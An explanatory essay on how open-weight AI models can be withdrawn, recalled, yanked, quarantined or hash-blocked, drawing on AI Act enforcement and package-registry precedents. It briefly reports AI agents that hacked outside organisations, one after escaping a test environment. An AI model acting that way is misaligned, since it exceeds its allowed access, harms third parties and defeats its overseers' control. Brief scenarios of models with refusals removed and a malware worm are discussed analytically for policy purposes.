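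If 300 derivatives name Alder-8B as their base model, the host can message their uploaders, but some will never reply. Someone who compressed the model only needs to run the script again on the new version. Someone who made an adapter has to test whether it still works, because it was trained to adjust the old weights. Someone who fine-tuned the old model on hospital leaflets would have to repeat the training, and may have deleted the data.

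Some of the 300 may no longer have the flaw, so the host should test them before warning everyone. Running the tester's 1,000 prompts on each model, at about 100 tokens per prompt, would take about 30 million tokens in total. For models with 8 billion weights, that is about 5×10¹⁷ operations, which one data-centre chip could do in a few hours. The host could then mark each model as affected or unaffected.

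The archivist's copy on the second catalogue has no base model listed, so this search would not find it. But the archivist only renamed the compressor's file, so its hash is unchanged. If the first host publishes the hashes of the affected files, the second can use them to identify the copy and add a warning to its listing.

A clinic that downloaded the leaflet model last year sees none of this unless its software checks for advisories when it loads the model. If the clinic does get the warning, it can have an ordinary calculator do the conversions instead of waiting for a corrected derivative. Nvidia recommends this kind of repair in the application. The clinic must then search its records for leaflets with the wrong dose and call the patients who received them.

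## Withdrawing and recalling a model

A model is much harder to get out of use when the people who hold copies like it as it is. The clinic acts on the dose warning because it wants its leaflets to be right, but Quill wants a model that refuses nothing, and a man who has saved the Mira adapter wants to keep it.

### Takedown, withdrawal, recall and remote disabling

A takedown removes one listing from one catalogue. The AI Act, in the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, defines two wider measures. Withdrawal is any measure meant to stop suppliers from offering a system already in the supply chain. Recall is any measure meant to have a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled after it has reached deployers, the Act's word for professional users. One way to carry out a recall is remote disabling, which means switching off a copy from a distance without the owner's help.

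If Alder deletes its page for Alder-8B, that is a takedown. If it also gets every other catalogue to stop offering the model, that is a withdrawal. Persuading Quill to delete the file from its servers would be a recall. Nobody can remotely disable Quill's copy, because the weights run without any online permission check.

Developers that keep their weights private can switch a model off whenever they like. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI gives six months' notice for its generally available models, Anthropic gives 60 days, and some preview models disappear after two weeks. Once a model is switched off, every app that used it has to use another one.

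### The Commission's power under Article 93

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's supply in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The article's only condition for a recall is that it must be "necessary and appropriate". A recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, presents recall as one way of enforcing providers' obligations, so a recall could presumably follow a serious breach as well as a dangerous evaluation result. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, may talk to the provider first. If the provider promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.

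Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request to withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not appear to have asked for a withdrawal or recall yet. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Asked about OpenAI's AI agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely, but notes that the Commission had not previously raised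 the possibility in connection with particular incidents.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent attacked one of them, Hugging Face, after escaping from a test environment. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Alder could not use that argument for a model it has already released to attract customers.

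Article 93 covers only providers. A host normally isn't the provider of the models it lists, so the Commission can't use the article to make Hugging Face delete one. The Commission probably couldn't send a request to the hobbyist either, because removing the refusals took less than a billionth of the computing that would make the hobbyist a provider under its guidelines.

That leaves Alder, which could delete its own listing, ask other hosts to remove their copies and publish a warning, but could not make Quill do anything. If Alder took these steps, it would probably avoid a fine, because the Act defines a recall by its aim and allows fines only for intentional or negligent failures. The definition of a recall covers AI systems, but a court would probably apply it to models too, because Article 93 uses the same word without redefining it. In practice, recalling an open model would mean withdrawing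 it and asking people to delete their copies.

### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, Microsoft tried to withdraw WizardLM-2, a family of open language models that researchers at Microsoft Research Asia had released. The largest was fine-tuned from a model by the French company Mistral. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, according to a report summarised on Slashdot. The board tests, for example, whether a model will produce violent or disturbing content.

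Microsoft deleted the model from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours of its release. On 16 April the team apologised in a post on X, reproduced by Android Authority, and said it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test and was completing it quickly.

By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to the same two sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, was already offering WizardLM-2 under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", which a search for the original name would miss. Microsoft had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone who has a copy pass it on.

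The WizardLM-2 case shows that even a few hours can be too long for a withdrawal to work, though the missed test isn't evidence that the model was any more harmful than similar ones. Microsoft could have avoided the problem by not letting the team publish until the board had approved the model. The software registry npm has offered a similar safeguard since May 2026, according to its owner, GitHub. Users can turn on staged publishing, which holds back each new release until somebody approves it separately.

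### When a widely used model disappears

In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image models. Many programs fetch the model they need by its catalogue name when they run, instead of including a copy. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) treats such models as a new kind of software dependency, meaning something a program needs but its author didn't write.

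One of the programs affected was Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image models. When a user loaded a derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a single file, Diffusers fetched the settings from Runway's page. After the deletion, loading failed even though the derivative was on the user's disk, unless the computer had already saved Runway's files. Users could get round the problem by naming another copy of those files.

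The model remained easy to find after Runway deleted it. When the user aki0327 complained on Hugging Face's forum that the page was missing and asked for access, somebody replied with a link to a copy. That copy's listing on Hugging Face has shown 2.36 million downloads. The deletion therefore did little to stop people using the model, but it broke software for people who had done nothing wrong.

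### Left-pad and the limits on unpublishing

On 22 March 2016, Azer Koçulu unpublished all 273 of his packages from npm after losing a dispute over the name of one of them. Among them was left-pad, a few lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, often without their developers knowing, because another package they used needed it.

Shortly after 2:30 pm Pacific time, npm began to see hundreds of failures a minute. Within ten minutes another programmer had published an identical replacement as version 1.0.0, but many projects still failed because they required version 0.0.3 specifically. npm then restored the original from a backup, which it had never done before, and finished at 4:55 pm.

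npm then limited what authors could delete. They could remove a version freely in its first 24 hours, but after that they had to ask the company, which would refuse if another package depended on it, according to InfoQ (2016). Within days, some users had published packages that depended on every other package in the registry, which would have stopped anyone from deleting anything. The company removed those packages, as npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) explains.

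npm's current rules let an author remove a new package within 72 hours of publishing it, provided nothing else in the registry depends on it. An older package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Otherwise npm advises the author to deprecate the package, which leaves it available but shows a warning to everyone who downloads it.

A similar rule for models would have stopped Runway from deleting Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had many derivatives, but would have let Microsoft delete WizardLM-2 if nobody had yet listed a derivative. To apply the rule, a catalogue would need to know about the derivatives, and uploaders often leave the base-model field blank. The rule would also need an exception for a developer who discovers that a popular model has memorised medical records.

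### Yanking and quarantine

PyPI, the main registry for Python software, has a gentler alternative to deletion. *PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019) proposed letting authors "yank" a release. Installation software then ignores that release unless the user asks for that exact version. New users get a better version, while old projects continue to work. The author can give a reason, which the software may display, and can reverse the decision.

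Yanking version 1.0 would suit the dose error. Anyone who requested Alder-8B without naming a version would get 1.1, while a researcher repeating an old experiment could still get 1.0 by naming it. The clinic's software could also still get 1.0 if a programmer had set it to always use that version, so the clinic would need a warning as well.

Yanking is unsuitable for a password stealer because people can still install a yanked package on request. PyPI can instead quarantine a project, which blocks all installation while staff investigate. PyPI (2024) explained that deleting a project was disruptive and practically irreversible, and that it had one full-time security employee. Quarantine let PyPI act on a suspicion and undo mistakes later. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook counted about 140 projects that PyPI had quarantined. Since 2025, PyPI has also marked quarantined projects in a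 standard way so that installation software can warn users (PyPI, 2025).

Hugging Face leaves a file online when a scanner marks it as unsafe. It could instead quarantine the file, blocking it at once and restoring it if the alarm proves false. Quarantine would have been useful with the fake Privacy Filter.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, shows how much a registry can do about malicious software and what it has to leave to users. When somebody installed an infected package, a script searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If the script found a key for publishing on npm, the worm used that key to infect the victim's own packages and spread to their users.

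GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September. It removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Blocking uploads mattered more, because the worm published new infected packages by itself and removing them one at a time would not have stopped it.

Neither measure cleaned infected computers or recovered stolen passwords, so that was left to the victims. On 23 September the American cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations, in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), to block connections to webhook.site and watch their networks for unusual behaviour.

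Deleted packages also survive on mirrors. npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* warns that several thousand copies of the registry exist, so people who publish a password by mistake should change it rather than rely on deletion. That remedy doesn't work for Mira's face or a patient's medical history, which can't be changed like a password.

To slow such attacks, GitHub's tool for updating packages has, since July 2026, waited until a new release is three days old before suggesting it, except for security fixes. Programs that load models could also wait before fetching a changed file, which would give scanners time to catch an edit like the one Mir2k made to its chat template.

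### Removing apps from phones and warning buyers

App stores can go further than package registries by deleting apps already installed on phones. In March 2011 Google found and removed more than 50 malicious apps from its Android store, then deleted them from about 260,000 phones without waiting for the owners to act. Google could do this because Android phones stay in contact with its servers and carry out commands sent from them. Apple confirmed in 2008 that it had a similar ability on the iPhone.

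A catalogue has no connection to a model once someone has downloaded it. A developer could build one by encrypting the weights and requiring a key from a server each time the model starts. But then people could no longer run the model offline, and anyone who copied the decrypted weights from the computer's memory would have a file that works without the key.

Sellers of physical goods can't remove them from people's homes either, so they rely on warning buyers. In January 2025 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission ordered Amazon to notify buyers of more than 400,000 products from outside sellers, including carbon monoxide alarms that didn't sound and hair dryers that could electrocute people. Amazon also had to offer refunds to buyers who proved they had disposed of the product. It had already sent buyers messages and credits, but the Commission considered these inadequate. The Commission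 treated Amazon as a distributor because it had stored and shipped the goods. In March 2025 Amazon sued in a federal court in Maryland to overturn the order, arguing that it was only a logistics provider for these sellers.

EU law places a similar duty directly on marketplaces. Under Article 32 of the Digital Services Act, a marketplace that learns a trader has used it to sell an illegal product must inform everyone who bought the product in the past six months, if it has their contact details. If it doesn't have contact details for all of them, it must publish the information. The EU's general product safety regulation also requires marketplaces to help ensure that affected buyers are told directly about a recall, and it bans words that play down the risk, such as "voluntary" and "precautionary", in recall notices.

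These duties will rarely apply to a catalogue, because a hobbyist who gives away a model isn't a trader and the downloader isn't a buyer. But reaching the people who have a recalled model is still a practical problem, as it is with other products. Amazon knew who had bought each hair dryer, while Hugging Face lets people download most models without logging in. Even people who receive a notice may not act on it. In 2017 the Commission's staff reported that consumers had returned, repaired or destroyed only about 6% of the recalled products they owned.

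### What each lever reaches

Suppose the first catalogue's host finally reads the visitor's report and decides that people should stop using the hobbyist's version of Alder-8B. The host can take five measures, and the table shows the reach of each.

| Lever | Hobbyist's listing | Compressor's 4-gigabyte file | Archivist's mirror | Quill's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the version | Stops new downloads | No effect | No effect | No effect |
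| Warnings in download software | Warns new downloaders | If the file's listing names its parent | If the software also checks hashes | If Quill's software checks whenever it starts |
| Messages to registered downloaders | Reaches those who logged in | If the host also writes to that file's downloaders | If the second catalogue cooperates | If Quill logged in to the second catalogue |
| File-hash blocklist | Stops exact copies | Once the list includes this file's own hash | If the second catalogue uses the list | No effect, unless Quill's software uses the list |
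| Notices to makers of descendants | Not needed | If the compressor declared the parent | No effect | No effect |

Blocking the version is quick and certain, but it affects only one of the four copies. It is still worth doing because it stops more people from getting the model through the hobbyist's page. On its own, though, it may just send them elsewhere. Nearly a thousand models that Civitai had removed were still available through CivArchive.

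A hash blocklist catches the archivist's mirror because renaming a file doesn't change its hash. The host has to list the compressor's file separately, since compression changed every number in it and therefore its hash. Converted copies also need their own entries. For example, an archive of Stable Diffusion 1.5 holds an exact copy and a smaller, less precise version, according to PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*. A list with only the original hash would miss the smaller one.

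Notifying the makers of models derived from a recalled one takes almost no effort, and someone who compresses popular models with a script may be glad to delete one that causes trouble. But the notices follow declared parent models, so they miss the archivist, who didn't declare one, and anyone who built on the archivist's file. An expert could establish the link by testing the weights, but only if somebody already suspected the file.

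Messages to downloaders would work better if more models were gated. Hugging Face gives the owner of a gated model the username and email address of everyone who asks for access, but that helps only if the owner will write to them. Alternatively, the host could keep the addresses and use them only for safety notices. That would create a record of who had downloaded which model, which the police or a downloader's partner might want to see. The host could reduce this risk by letting people subscribe to warnings about a file without giving a name, and by deleting old addresses.

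Only a check in the software that loads a model could affect Quill's copy. The software could compute the file's hash and look it up in a public list, or download the whole list so that nobody learned which models the user had. A list of 100,000 entries at 32 bytes each would take up 3.2 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the compressor's file.

Quill might well turn the check off. It chose the file because the model no longer refuses requests, so a warning about that would tell it nothing new. The clinic would have good reason to leave the check on, as would anyone at risk from a hidden password stealer. Warnings are therefore most useful for faults and malicious files, where the person with the copy is a likely victim. When the victim is somebody else, a host has to rely mainly on making the model harder to get.

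To stop the threats to Dana, someone has to act against Quill or its customer. Dana could write to Quill, ask a court to order it to stop, or complain to the company that rents it servers. Quill could close the customer's account in a minute without changing the model.

### Censorship and research

Critics of such powers fear that whoever controls a blocklist could use it against lawful work. They have a good example from 2009, when Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle readers because the seller had no right to publish them. Amazon refunded the customers, but one student's notes became useless because the text they referred to was gone. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised and called the deletion stupid.

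A government could demand the same treatment for a model that mocks its leader. A company that both runs a catalogue and develops models, as Nvidia would after buying Hugging Face, could be slow to clear a rival's model after a false alarm. Mistakes alone could do a lot of damage. npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and GitHub calculates that wrongly flagging even 1% of them would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases, so a person confirms each detection before GitHub acts.

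Researchers worry that if a model disappears, nobody can check the published experiments that used it. Some also need models without refusals to study how refusals fail, or malicious files to build scanners. Runway's deletion also shows that a company's decision can break an ordinary project whose author has never dealt with that company.

The usual reply is that hosts already delete whatever they like, often without explanation, so formal measures with rules would be an improvement. This is persuasive for quarantine and yanking, which a host can reverse, but less so for a blocklist shared by every catalogue, since a wrongly listed developer has nowhere else to go. This is another reason to limit a shared list to files that few people would defend.

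Remote disabling deserves more suspicion than any other measure. It would catch people like Quill, but it would also let somebody switch off a hospital's model by mistake or on a government's orders. Determined abusers would strip out the mechanism, so honest users would bear most of the risk. A warning that the owner can override gives the clinic nearly all the protection it needs without that danger.

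Hosts can meet the researchers' objection by keeping the files they block. The first catalogue could take the hobbyist's model off its public pages, publish its hash and the reason for removal, and give the file to researchers who identify themselves and explain what they want to test. Researchers could then still check old experiments. The adapter of Mira should be treated differently because hardly any research depends on being able to make fake nudes of her. Once the police have any evidence they need, the host can delete the file and keep the hash.
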